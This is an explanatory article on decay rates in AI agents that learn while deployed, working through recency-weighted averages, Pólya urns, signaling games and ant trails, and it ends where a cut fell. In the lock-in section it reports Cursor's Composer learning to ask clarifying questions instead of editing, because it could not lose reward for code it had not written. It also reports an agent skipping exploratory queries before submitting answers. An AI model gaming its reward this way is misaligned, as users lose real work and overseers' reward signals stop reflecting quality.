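# Forgetting and decay rates in AI agents that learn during deployment

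## How deployed agents learn from success, and what decay means

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or querying a database, and observing the results. Most agents in use today run on a large language model, and many carry nothing they learn from one session to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent usually receives a task, reasons, calls its tools, delivers an answer and then resets, discarding what it learned. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) notes that most AI systems stay the same after release while the world keeps changing.

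When an agent learns during deployment, a past success leaves a trace, which is anything that makes the same behavior more likely next time, such as a number, a written note, or a change in the model's weights. The decay rate, written ρ, is the fraction of its strength that a trace loses at each step. An agent with a very low rate can keep acting on successes that stopped being relevant long ago, while one with a very high rate reacts to every chance result. How severe each problem gets can largely be calculated.

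### The loop

An agent learns from success in a loop. It acts, and a user, a test suite or a grading program scores the outcome. A good score strengthens the trace of that action, which makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, ran this loop under controlled conditions. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, a stream of related tasks in each of four environments (a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database), 109 tasks in all. The agent made 16 parallel attempts at a task in each round. A grader returned a reward between 0 and 1 and text feedback, such as how many tests had passed. The learning mechanism then stored selected attempts in the context, the text that the model reads before it acts. Only the first round at each task counted toward the score, so any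 gain had to come from earlier tasks. The agent succeeded in 28.8% of attempts when it retained nothing, and in 49.4% with the best method of retaining experience in the context.

The tilt also showed in the agent's behavior. On the app tasks, it almost stopped looking up documentation, presumably because the calls that had worked were already in its context. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without first running any exploratory queries. It succeeded more often on these tasks but also submitted more wrong answers. Each score applies to a whole attempt, including any shortcuts, so the loop cannot determine which steps earned it.

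The loop is also self-reinforcing because the agent tries actions with strong traces more often, which creates more chances to renew those traces, and rarely tries the alternatives.

### Where the traces sit

The simplest trace is a number called a value estimate. For example, a newsletter program can keep a running estimate of the share of readers who open mail sent at each hour of the day, and favor the hour with the highest estimate.

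Agents built on language models more often keep memory records. A coding assistant may write down the conventions of a repository and read them back weeks later. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation for its Claude models describes these records as files that the model can create, read, update and delete, and that persist between sessions. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the management of such a store into three operations. Formation turns what happened into candidate records, evolution merges them with existing ones, and retrieval selects what the model will see before its next action. Forgetting happens mainly during evolution, when a system may resolve conflicts between records or discard those of little use.

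Several agents can also share a workspace. A group of customer-support agents might all read and add to one file of fixes that worked, so that one agent's success biases another that never saw the outcome. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes such stores, with a log of which agent and session each memory came from and a way to restore earlier versions. Ants do something similar with pheromone, a scent they lay on the ground, which evaporates.

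Finally, the trace can be a change in the model's weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions. The system turns those reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. A lesson stored in the weights has no date or separate location, so nobody can delete it the way they would delete a file. Later training may overwrite it, along with skills that nobody wanted to lose (catastrophic forgetting).

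### Four ways to forget

Under exponential decay, a trace loses the same fraction, ρ, of its remaining weight at every step. After k steps without renewal, it keeps (1 − ρ)^k of its original weight. Its half-life, the number of steps until half the weight is left, is about 0.69/ρ when ρ is small. The memory length, 1/ρ, is roughly the number of recent steps that hold most of the total weight. At ρ = 0.01, the half-life is about 69 steps and the memory length is 100 steps, and the last 100 steps hold about 63% of the total weight.

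A sliding window keeps the most recent outcomes at full weight and drops the rest. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared a sliding window of past attempts with a frozen store, which filled the context once and admitted nothing afterwards. When only successful attempts were stored, the window scored 47.9% and the frozen store 49.4%. When failures were stored too, the window led by 46.3% to 43.5%. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The environments also stayed the same throughout, so old records had little chance to become false and forgetting them could help little.

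A fixed expiry date removes a trace at a set age, say 30 days. Unlike a window, it counts time rather than outcomes. After 30 days with no new outcomes, the store is empty under the expiry rule but unchanged under a window.

In the last form of decay, each use of a trace resets its age to zero or increases its strength. This effect is called renewal by use. A note that the agent consults every day therefore never ages, whether it is right or wrong, and only neglected notes disappear.

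What counts as a step also matters. Pheromone evaporates continuously from every path, even those no ant is walking, whereas an action's value estimate normally changes only when the agent tries that action. The estimate therefore doesn't decay while the action goes unused.

### The recency-weighted average

The standard rule for updating a value estimate Q after a reward R is

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

The difference R − Q is the error of the old estimate, and the step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the new reward. The new estimate is therefore (1 − α)Q + αR. Replace the old Q by the update that produced it, then do the same with the one before, and after n rewards the estimate is

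αRₙ + α(1 − α)Rₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²Rₙ₋₂ + … + (1 − α)ⁿQ₁

where Q₁ is the starting guess. The weights add up to one. A reward from k trials back has the weight α(1 − α)^k, which is exponential decay with ρ = α. So α does two jobs at once: it is the rate at which old rewards lose weight, and it is also the share of the estimate that the newest reward gets. An agent with this rule cannot forget faster without also reacting more strongly to its latest result.

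A plain average uses the same update with a step size of 1/n, which shrinks as experience grows. As a result, every reward has the same weight, however old it is.

Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, sort learning methods by how they cope with a nonstationary environment, one in which the rewards of actions change over time. One common cause of change is that other agents in the same environment are learning too. Their two simplest categories are "ignore" and "forget", and the plain average and the constant step size are about the plainest examples of each. (The more elaborate categories involve models of the other agents.)

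Suppose an action has always given a reward of 1, so the agent's estimate for it is 1, but from today it gives 0. Another action gives 0.5, and the agent estimates this correctly. The agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, so it keeps choosing the old action until that action's estimate falls to 0.5. With a constant step size α, the estimate after n failures is (1 − α)ⁿ, which drops below 0.5 on the 7th trial at α = 0.1 and on the 69th at α = 0.01. If the estimate is instead a plain average that starts with 1,000 past successes, it takes 1,000 failures to fall to 0.5.

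The length of the good period doesn't affect the first two figures. But an agent that uses a plain average becomes harder to correct the longer it has been doing well. After 10,000 successes, it would take 10,000 failures to offset them.

Something similar happens with written memories. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test in which the facts changed. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that let the latest entry override older ones also scored 0.21, so a failure to discount old records is probably not the whole explanation. The formulas are exact only for value estimates. A language model that reads ten notes does not average them. An experimenter has to remove a note and see whether the choice changes to learn how much that note weighs.

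### The price of a short memory

A larger α lets the agent adapt faster but shortens its memory. In the worked example, α = 1 would work best because the agent would switch after a single failure. Real rewards are noisy, though, and an agent with a short memory averages over few of them, so its estimates are less reliable.

The same formula has a long history in factory quality control, where engineers use it to notice when a process has drifted, and the course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derive how noisy it is. Let the rewards be independent, each with variance σ². The variance of a weighted sum is then the sum of the squared weights times σ², which in the long run gives

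α²σ²(1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …) = σ²α/(2 − α)

| Estimate | Weight of the newest reward | Trials to fall from 1 to 0.5 | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 10% | 7 | 0.053σ² |
| α = 0.01 | 1% | 69 | 0.005σ² |
| Plain average over 1,000 rewards | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.001σ² |

An estimate with α = 0.1 is as noisy as a plain average over 19 rewards, even after the agent has collected thousands. If an agent regularly tries two actions that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, the worse action will have the higher estimate about a quarter of the time at α = 0.1 and about 2% of the time at α = 0.01.

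A sliding window has the same trade-off. Averaging the last 19 rewards gives an estimate as noisy as an exponential average with α = 0.1. In the worked example, the window's average takes 10 trials to fall below 0.5, compared with 7 for the exponential average. After 19 failures, the window contains no rewards from the good period, while the exponential estimate is still about 0.14.

### Lock-in, exploration and recovery time

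Lock-in is a state in which an agent or group keeps making a choice because earlier rewards reinforced it, though a better one is available. Researchers can measure it by running the same agent many times in the same environment, with only chance differing between runs, and counting the runs in which it still makes the inferior choice more than half the time after a long period. If the runs settle on different actions, early luck determined which one each run settled on. Lock-in can happen even when the environment doesn't change. In a textbook simulation with ten actions and noisy but stable rewards, a learner that averaged each action's past rewards and always took the action with the highest average found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action had been disappointing, and it never went back to it.

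Exploration is the share of choices that go to actions other than the one with the strongest trace. Many algorithms set an exploration floor, which is a minimum probability of choosing each action regardless of its record. Decay in a value estimate is no substitute for this floor. If the old action in the worked example still yields a reward of 1 while the rival's reward improves from 0.5 to 2, the old action's estimate does not fall at any α. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate therefore never tries the rival and cannot detect the improvement. With a floor of 5%, it tries the rival about once in 20 steps. At α = 0.1, the rival's estimate passes 1 after 4 trials, or about 80 steps. At α = 0.01, this takes 41 trials, or about 820 steps.

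Those 80 and 820 steps are recovery times. Recovery time is the number of steps from a change, or from the discovery of a bad habit, until the agent mostly makes the better choice. "Mostly" needs a threshold, such as more than half of the next 100 choices.

A recovery time also needs a stated starting point. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall, and the team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A recovery time measured from the discovery leaves out the period when the habit was growing unnoticed, so it can be short even for an agent that spent a long time doing the wrong thing.

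## When forgetting prevents lock-in and when it causes it

The agent in the worked examples always took the action with the higher estimate. Many learners instead choose in proportion to their traces, so an option with 70% of the total weight is chosen 70% of the time. Mathematicians have studied these learners for about a century, and their results on forgetting seem to conflict. Faster forgetting frees the learner from a poor early choice in some models, but in others it locks the learner into whichever option chance favored first.

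### A learner that forgets nothing

The simplest of these learners is the Pólya urn. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes its original form, in which the urn starts with one red and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it along with a new ball of the same color. The balls are the traces, and every draw counts as a success, whatever its color. Neither color is better, so any lasting preference is due to chance.

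Early draws matter most. If the first ball is red, the share of red goes from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas the thousandth draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share settles because the steps shrink, but the value it settles on is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Economists called this effect lock-in, although neither color is better here.

This is because the probability of a sequence depends on the number of red draws, not their order. Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and black, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The draws therefore behave like tosses of a coin whose bias someone picked at random beforehand. After 10 draws with 8 reds, the final share of red will be about 0.75, give or take 0.12, and after 100 draws with 80 reds, about 0.79, give or take 0.04.

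The final split tends to be more extreme when each draw adds more balls relative to the number in the urn at the start. Yu, Alajaji and Gharesifard (2026), in *Pólya Threshold Graphs*, state that if an urn starts with R red and B black balls and gains Δ new balls after each draw, the final share of red follows a Beta distribution with parameters R/Δ and B/Δ. If the urn starts with one ball of each color and each draw adds one ball, one color ends up with more than 90% of the balls in one run in five. If each draw adds ten balls, this happens in about four runs in five.

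### The same urn with decay

With decay, every ball loses a fraction ρ of its weight at each step, just before the new ball goes in. The total weight settles at 1/ρ, where decay removes one ball's worth of weight per step and the draw adds one. From then on, the newest ball holds a share ρ of the total, whereas in the plain urn its share keeps shrinking, roughly as 1/n. Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models*, put the newest ball's share under decay at roughly the larger of 1/n and ρ. The two urns therefore behave much alike for about the first 1/ρ steps. After that, the proportions in the plain urn settle, while those in the urn with decay keep changing.

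If X is the share of red, a red draw moves it to X + ρ(1 − X) and a black draw moves it to X − ρX. This is the recency-weighted average with α = ρ, except that X now also determines the chance that the next draw is red. Red comes up with probability X, so the expected change is ρX(1 − X) − ρX(1 − X) = 0. The share therefore has no tendency to rise or fall, but the size of its steps doesn't depend on how many draws have been made, so it can settle only at 0 or 1, where the next draw is certain. Aletti and Crimaldi (2019) prove in *The Rescaled Pólya Urn* that the urn ends up with a single color, and that each color's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share.

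The speed of this process is easy to calculate. The product X(1 − X) measures how mixed the urn is, and its expected value falls by a factor of 1 − ρ² at each step. It halves about every 69 steps at ρ = 0.1 and about every 6,900 steps at ρ = 0.01. So ten times faster forgetting produces lock-in a hundred times sooner. (The same movement by chance alone occurs in ant colony algorithms, where researchers call it genetic drift.)

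With forgetting, the share X of a color that isn't drawn shrinks by the fraction ρ at every step, so its chances of being drawn over all future steps add up to a finite number, X/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a color whose share has fallen to 5% has about a 60% chance of never appearing again. In the plain urn, the share of a neglected color falls only as 1/n, so the sum is infinite and the color always comes back.

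At ρ = 1, all the old weight disappears at each step and only the latest ball remains. Every later draw repeats the first, so the learner with the shortest possible memory locks in immediately.

In *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, Skyrms and Pemantle used such urns to model people choosing whom to visit. Each of ten agents starts with equal weights for the other nine, and each visit adds 1 to the weight of the agent visited. In one run of 1,000 rounds without discounting, one agent came to visit another more than half the time, although all visits were equally pleasant. With discounting, each agent eventually visits only one partner.

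### What two permanent balls change

Aletti and Crimaldi's main model adds some balls that never decay. These act as an exploration floor and reverse the result, because no color can disappear. The share of red fluctuates forever, but over a long run the proportion of red draws matches the proportion of red among the permanent balls.

Suppose there is one permanent ball of each color. The total weight is then 2 + 1/ρ, so each color keeps a probability of at least 1/(2 + 1/ρ) of being drawn. That is 2.4% at ρ = 0.025 and 25% at ρ = 0.5. A chance preference for one color also fades. Aletti and Crimaldi's formulas imply that its expected size shrinks by the fraction 2ρ/(2 + 1/ρ) per step, so it halves in about 580 steps at ρ = 0.025 and in two to three steps at ρ = 0.5.

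Faster forgetting thus causes lock-in sooner when the urn has no permanent balls, but ends a chance preference sooner when it has two. The second effect requires the floor to be a fixed amount of weight, so that decay lowers the weight of past successes relative to it.

### How long a trap takes to close

In the urn without a floor, nothing pulls the share back toward the middle. Many systems have such a pull, and they can take so long to lock in that nobody ever sees it happen.

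Pemantle and Skyrms show this with a game called Three's Company. At each step, every agent in a group invites two others, and its chance of picking a given pair is proportional to the product of its weights for the two. All trios are equally rewarding. Each of the three pairs within a trio gains 1 in weight, and all earlier weights lose the fraction ρ (x in the paper). Without discounting, a state in which everyone plays equally with everyone else is stable. In a group of six, a pair with 10% more weight than the others gets only about 4% more reinforcement, so its advantage shrinks. The extra reinforcement is this small partly because other agents invite both members of the pair regardless of the pair's own weight.

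With discounting, the group nevertheless splits sooner or later into cliques that never mix again, and this holds for every ρ between 0 and 1. Six agents end up as two trios. Once a split has lasted for a while, the weights across it have decayed to almost nothing and nobody renews them. But Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, got simulation results that seemed to contradict their own theorem. They ran the six-agent game 1,000 times at each of four decay rates, for up to a million steps:

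| Decay rate ρ | Runs that split into two trios |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 994 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0 |

The waiting time explains this. It grows at least as fast as exp(c/ρ), where c is a constant that depends on group size. On average, the group moves back toward the even mix, so a split needs a run of chance events that all push the same way for about one memory length. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length.

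If a group that hasn't yet split is always equally likely to split at the next step, the counts give a rough estimate of the average wait before a split. At ρ = 0.4, 994 runs split within a million steps, which implies an average wait of about 200,000 steps. At ρ = 0.3, only 13 did, which implies about 76 million. Extending the same exponential to ρ = 0.2 gives roughly 10 trillion steps, which is consistent with none of those runs splitting. In practice, a group with ρ = 0.2 behaves as if it had no trap.

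A system that forgets nothing can take just as long to reach its long-run behavior. Friedman's urn, a variant of the Pólya urn, also adds balls of the color that was not drawn. Pemantle gives the example of adding 1,000 balls of the drawn color and one of the other, where the share of each color still converges to exactly one half. But each draw changes the shares less as the urn fills, and an early lead for one color shrinks only in proportion to the number of draws raised to the power −0.002. Halving that lead takes about 10^150 times as many draws.

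Skyrms and Pemantle saw a milder case with three agents and no discounting, where each visit strengthened the bond on both sides. In theory, each agent eventually divides its visits equally between the other two. But in roughly one run out of ten, two of the agents were still almost always visiting the third after 1,000 rounds. The probability of this falls with the cube root of the number of rounds, so a thousand times more rounds make it only ten times less likely.

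### Forgetting a poor convention

All the choices in these models give the same reward, so getting stuck on one doesn't reduce what the agent earns. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) studies a game in which getting stuck reduces the reward a good deal. It is called a Lewis signaling game, after the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends one of several terms. A receiver sees only the term and chooses an act. If the act fits the state, both get a reward. The terms mean nothing at first, so the players have to develop a language by learning from their successes.

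The sender keeps an urn for each state, with balls that stand for terms, and the receiver keeps an urn for each term, with balls that stand for acts. Each player adds a ball for the choice it just made after a success and changes nothing after a failure. With three equally likely states, the players can end up in a partial pooling equilibrium, which neither can improve on alone. The sender uses term 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and the receiver responds to term 1 by guessing between the two. They always succeed in state 3 and succeed half the time in the other two, so the overall success rate is 2/3. If the sender alone starts using a separate term for state 2, the receiver misunderstands it and the success rate drops to 1/2.

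Barrett and Zollman ran each version of the game 1,000 times, with a million rounds per run, and counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80%. Without forgetting, 9.6% of runs failed with three states and three terms, 21.9% with four of each, and 59.4% with eight of each. These failures are lock-in in the full sense, because a perfect language was available in every run.

They then tried three learning rules that forget. The one closest to the urn with decay is the adjustable reference point model, which psychologists designed to fit human behavior. A player multiplies all the weights in the urn it has just used by 1 − φ, where φ is the decay rate. It then adds the payoff minus a reference point, which tracks the payoff the player has become used to, so a failure takes weight away from the choice that led to it. No weight can fall below 0.0001.

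With three equally likely states and φ = 0.001, only 0.3% of runs failed. But the rule also punishes failure, which helps by itself, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting. In the eight-state game, a rule without decay that added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure raised the share of runs in the highest success bracket from 41% to 89%.

A better test changes only φ. Barrett and Zollman did this in a harder game, in which one state came up 80% of the time and the other two 10% each:

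| φ | Average success rate | Success rate of the best run | Runs below 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 94.4% | 99.7% | 36.4% |
| 0.01 | 98.6% | 98.7% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 96.5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 93.7% | 93.8% | 0% |

At the slowest decay rate, more than a third of the runs got stuck, though the best runs came close to perfection. None got stuck at φ = 0.01, the best of the four rates, which gives a memory length of 100 uses of an urn. Faster decay than that only made the language less precise, because the players also forgot the evidence for a good convention.

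The smoothed reinforcement rule is the recency-weighted average, with a step size δ. A player makes each choice with a probability proportional to e^(λq), where q is the choice's estimated reward and λ sets how strongly small differences in q affect the choice. A success earns a reward of 2, a failure earns 0, and all estimates start at 1. At λ = 10, the share of runs that reached almost perfect signaling within 10,000 rounds was 51.1% at δ = 0.001, 96.7% at δ = 0.01, and 99.9% at δ = 0.99.

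The payoffs explain most of this. A choice that works half the time pays 1 on average, the same as the starting estimate for an untried choice. With a small δ, its estimate stays near 1. With δ = 0.99, a single failure cuts the estimate from about 2 to 0.02, and the player tries something else. But part of the gap is probably due to slow learning. If the sender spreads its choices evenly, each combination of state and term gets about 1,100 trials in 10,000 rounds, and at δ = 0.001 an estimate still retains a third of its starting value after that many updates. Forgetting also didn't help players who chose too randomly. At λ = 5, no run reached almost perfect signaling at any δ.

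The most forgetful rule is win-stay/lose-randomize. A player repeats its last choice for a given state or term if that choice succeeded, and otherwise picks at random. Barrett and Zollman prove that players who follow this rule reach a perfect language with probability 1, for any number of states. While the language is imperfect, some state will eventually produce a failure, and the random choices that follow can always lead toward a perfect language. Once the players have a perfect language, they never fail again, so they keep it.

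This rule has the same one-step memory that locked the urn onto its first draw, but failures never occur in the urn process. The rule is vulnerable to occasional mistakes. If a player mishears a term or slips, that single error makes both players randomize, which can cause further failures and move them away from a language that was working perfectly.

Agents can also avoid lock-in without forgetting. Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell (2012), in *Inventing new signals*, let players add new signals during the game and found that this helps them avoid pooling. Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, proves that a learning rule made of a series of yes-or-no decisions reaches an optimal language whenever there are as many signals as states. The plain urn rule also always succeeds with two equally likely states, so forgetting is useful only when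 agents could get stuck in a poor convention.

### When the right answer changes

In these games, the act that fits each state stays the same. *Learning to signal in a dynamic world* (Alexander, 2014) studies games in which that act changes during play. Neither plain reinforcement nor an earlier model that combined reinforcement with forgetting learned to signal in this environment. Reinforcement that discounted the past did, so success depended on how the learner forgot as well as whether it forgot.

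Discounting can greatly shorten the time a new act needs to catch up with an old one. Suppose the receiver's urn for some term holds 1,000 balls for the old act and one for the act that is now correct. The old act no longer earns anything, but under the plain rule its balls stay in the urn, so the new act needs about 8,500 draws on average to catch up. In an urn with ρ = 0.01 and one permanent ball for each act, decay has held the old act's weight to about 100, and this weight now halves every 69 draws. Ignoring chance fluctuations, the new act catches up after about 180 draws.

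In Alexander's model, discounting also made the meanings of terms change over time, which he calls linguistic drift. *Signaling in an Unknown World*, which builds on the model, adds that frequent signals drift less than rare ones. That fits with renewal by use, since a common term gets many successes within one memory length, while a rare one may get none. Discounting can handle only a limited amount of change, since communication does not easily emerge and last when new states keep arriving at a constant rate.

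### Forgetting compared with the pace of decisions

So far, the learner has made a new choice at every step, but many agents keep a choice for a while. A coding agent, for example, might pick a test framework and use it for weeks. Xu and Yun (2019), in *Reinforcement with Fading Memories*, treat the rate of forgetting and the rate of decisions separately.

In the model, action k brings in rewards at an average rate λₖ while the agent sticks with it. Each reward stays in memory for a random time with mean m. When the agent occasionally gets a chance to revise its choice, it picks action k with a probability proportional to the number of rewards it remembers from k, or to a floor of α₀m if that is larger. The exact results are for very long memories, but simulations with m = 200 came fairly close to them.

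For example, suppose an agent has four actions with reward rates λₖ of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and a floor of α₀ = 0.5. If the agent revises its choice much faster than its memories fade, the best action gets a share of 1 − 3 × 0.5/8, or 81%, and each of the others gets 0.5/8, or 6%. If it revises its choice much more slowly than its memories fade, the shares are proportional to λₖ + 3 × 0.5, which is 9.5, 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5, and the best action gets only 37%.

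| Reward rate of the action | Share of choices, fast revision | Share of choices, slow revision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81% | 37% |
| 6 | 6% | 29% |
| 4 | 6% | 21% |
| 2 | 6% | 13% |
| Average reward rate earned | 7.25 | 5.77 |

Under fast revision, the actions compete for weight, and their total weight settles at 8, measured in units of m. An action with a reward rate of 8 then regains weight as fast as it loses it. An action with a rate of 6 regains only three quarters of what it loses, so its weight shrinks until it reaches the floor. This is why the second-best action does no better than the worst.

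Under slow revision, the agent has forgotten nearly everything except its current action by the time it chooses again, so it mildly prefers good actions but cannot compare two of them. If its current action is the best one, that action has a weight of 8 and the other three have 0.5 each, so the agent stays with probability 8/9.5, or 84%. If its current action is the worst, the agent stays with probability 2/3.5, or 57%.

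The floor also allows recovery under fast revision. Suppose the agent has settled on the action with a rate of 6. The total weight is then 6, so the floor gives the best action 0.5/6, or about 8%, of the choices. Those choices raise its weight to 8 × 0.5/6 = 0.67, which is above the floor, and the weight keeps growing until the agent chooses it most of the time. This takes several memory lifetimes, so a shorter memory speeds up recovery as long as revision remains much faster than forgetting. Without a floor, the probability of choosing a completely forgotten action stays at zero.

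A floor α₀ above 8/4 = 2 is too high for the agent with fast revision, which then chooses completely at random because it switches before any action can build up more weight than the floor. At α₀ = 2.5, it takes the best action 25% of the time, while the agent with slow revision still takes it 31% of the time. Xu and Yun's theorem doesn't cover agents that revise and forget at similar speeds, which may well include many real agents.

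### Which effect wins

The results seem contradictory because the models make different assumptions about what gets renewed. Forgetting removes traces that nothing renews. When a poor signaling language fails, part of its old weight isn't renewed, so decay weakens the convention. In the Pólya urn, every draw succeeds, so the leading color keeps renewing itself and decay falls mainly on the color that isn't being drawn. A poor choice that always brings some reward is closer to the urn than to the signaling game, which is why ant colonies can stay trapped on a trail to poorer food.

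Whether decay helps therefore depends first on how the early choice performs. If the choice is poor and fails visibly, faster forgetting helps the agent abandon it sooner. If the choice is good, forgetting only reduces precision, as it did in the signaling game once φ rose above 0.01. An agent's designer usually doesn't know in advance which case applies.

The alternatives also have to remain available. Barrett and Zollman's rules ensure this by setting a minimum weight, choosing at random after a failure, or always giving every option some chance of being chosen. An agent with written memory may have no record of the alternative, and then deleting old notes on the favored method will not by itself make the agent try another. The numbers from these models, like the averaging formulas, don't carry over directly to language models.

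Finally, a trap matters only if the agent runs long enough to reach it. Suppose an agent makes 200 choices a day among equally good options, choosing each in proportion to its discounted successes, without a floor. At ρ = 0.01, its choices lose half their initial variety in about 35 days. At ρ = 0.001, this takes more than nine years, and the agent will probably have been replaced by then. However, if one option later becomes much better, the agent with ρ = 0.001 has ten times as much weight from past successes to overcome.

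## Why an ant trail outlives its evaporation

Ants that take a long route to food still reach it, so the poorer route never fails. They lay fresh pheromone along the way, which draws more ants onto the route. Each ant's pheromone fades within hours, but the trail can last as long as ants keep walking it. This renewal by use can keep a colony on a poor route long after the original pheromone has gone.

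### The double bridge

Biologists study this with a double bridge, which connects a nest to a food source by two branches. *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999) describes a version in which the branches are equally long and start without pheromone. Argentine ants use both branches at first. Then, by chance, a few more ants take one branch, which gathers more pheromone, so most of the later ants take it too.

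If one branch is shorter, the colony usually settles on it, although no ant compares the two. The ants that took the shorter branch reach the food and start back first, so their branch gets its pheromone earlier.

That head start exists only if both branches are open from the beginning. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, gave colonies a long path and added a shorter one after the ants had established a trail. In most trials, the majority of the ants stayed on the long path.

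A simple formula reproduces the choices on the equal bridge. If U ants have used the upper branch and L the lower one, the next ant takes the upper branch with probability

(k + U)² / [(k + U)² + (k + L)²]

The constant k represents the attraction of an unmarked branch. Dorigo and colleagues report that k ≈ 20 and an exponent of about 2 fit the experiments. If the first 20 ants all take the upper branch, the next ant follows them with probability 40²/(40² + 20²), or 80%. With an exponent of 1, the probability would be 67%.

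This formula counts every ant that ever crossed, so it leaves out evaporation. Dorigo and colleagues consider the loss negligible in a trial of about an hour, but that depends on which half-life is right. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, cite half-lives of about 30 minutes for a synthetic version of the active compound and about 4 hours for extracts from the ants themselves. In an hour, a trail that no ant renews would lose 75% of its strength with the shorter half-life and 16% with the longer one.

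### The evaporation threshold

Adding evaporation takes one more term. Let u and v be the trail levels on the two branches, and let one step be one ant crossing the bridge. At each step, a branch gains q times the probability that the ant chooses it and loses the fraction ρ of its level. On average,

change in u = q(k + u)² / [(k + u)² + (k + v)²] − ρu

and the same holds for v with the two levels swapped. The two probabilities add up to one, so the total gains q and loses ρ(u + v) per step. It therefore settles at T = q/ρ, whichever branch the ants prefer.

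When both trails are steady, each branch's gain equals its loss, so the ratio of the levels equals the ratio of the probabilities:

u/v = (k + u)² / (k + v)²

Multiplying out gives k²(u − v) = uv(u − v), so either the trails are equal or uv = k². Two levels that sum to T can have the product k² only if T is at least 2k, so when T is below 2k, the even split is the only steady state.

When T is above 2k, the even split still exists but is unstable. Suppose one trail is above the even level T/2 by a small amount d and the other is below it by d. Under the squared rule, the leading trail gets an extra share of about d/(k + T/2) of the ants. Those ants add about qd/(k + T/2) of pheromone, while the extra evaporation is ρd. The lead grows if q/(k + T/2) is greater than ρ, which is equivalent to T > 2k.

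With k = 20, the threshold is T = 40, where the ants divide 50:50. At T = 50 the trails settle at 40 and 10, a split of 80:20, and at T = 100 they settle at about 96 and 4. If each crossing adds one unit of pheromone, these totals correspond to evaporation of 2.5%, 2% and 1% per crossing. A small drop in the evaporation rate can therefore move a colony from an even split to a strong preference for one trail.

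Faster evaporation therefore ends a preference that arose by chance, as it did in the urn with permanent balls. The constant k has the same effect as those balls because it doesn't evaporate.

Traffic matters as much as evaporation. Pheromone evaporates over time, so less is lost between ants when they cross the bridge more often. With a half-life of 30 minutes, T passes 40 when about one ant crosses per minute. With a half-life of 4 hours, one ant every nine minutes is enough. These figures are rough because they combine the fitted k with half-lives from other experiments, but laboratory colonies of another species sent about 35 ants a minute over a similar bridge, well above both thresholds.

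The calculation also shows how a trail outlives its pheromone. On a steady trail with a half-life of 30 minutes, the average age of the pheromone is about 43 minutes, whether the trail is a day or a month old. If the ants disappeared, 94% of the pheromone would evaporate in two hours.

With more than two equal branches, the even split stays stable until T exceeds k times the number of branches. Nicolis and Deneubourg (*Emerging patterns and food recruitment in ants*, 1999) analyze any number of food sources, including cases where one differs from the rest. They find that a colony may come to prefer one source or a group of sources, depending on the surroundings, even though the rule each ant follows stays the same.

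### When a better branch opens late

So far the two branches have been equally good. Now suppose all the ants are on one branch when a second opens that leads to richer food. Dorigo and colleagues note that some ants lay more pheromone for richer food, so let each crossing add two units to the new branch and one to the old, with k = 20 as before. The last two columns of the table follow from the same equations, where T is the total that the old food alone would sustain.

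| Evaporation per crossing | T | Split between identical branches | Final share of the better branch | Crossings until it leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 50:50 | 84% | about 40 |
| 2.5% | 40 | 50:50 | 95% | about 120 |
| 2% | 50 | 80:20 | 97% | about 180 |
| 1% | 100 | 96:4 | 99% | about 1,100 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 99:1 | 1% | never |

The trap closes at T ≈ 126. Below that, the few ants that try the new branch leave enough pheromone to attract more ants than the last time, and the new trail slowly builds up. Above it, their pheromone evaporates before enough others follow. (Chance could still free the colony, but only through an unusual run of ants choosing the new branch.)

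As long as the colony escapes, slower evaporation makes it more decisive, raising the final share from 84% to 99%. But recovery slows sharply near the threshold, taking about 11 memory lengths at T = 100 compared with about two at T = 20.

The example is about food quality and doesn't exactly fit the long-path experiment, because a shorter branch doesn't necessarily get more pheromone per trip. Much of its advantage is that the first ants return sooner, which no longer helps once the other branch has a strong trail. At T = 100, the first ant to reach the fork after a new branch opens has less than a 3% chance of taking that branch.

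### Linear and disproportionate responses

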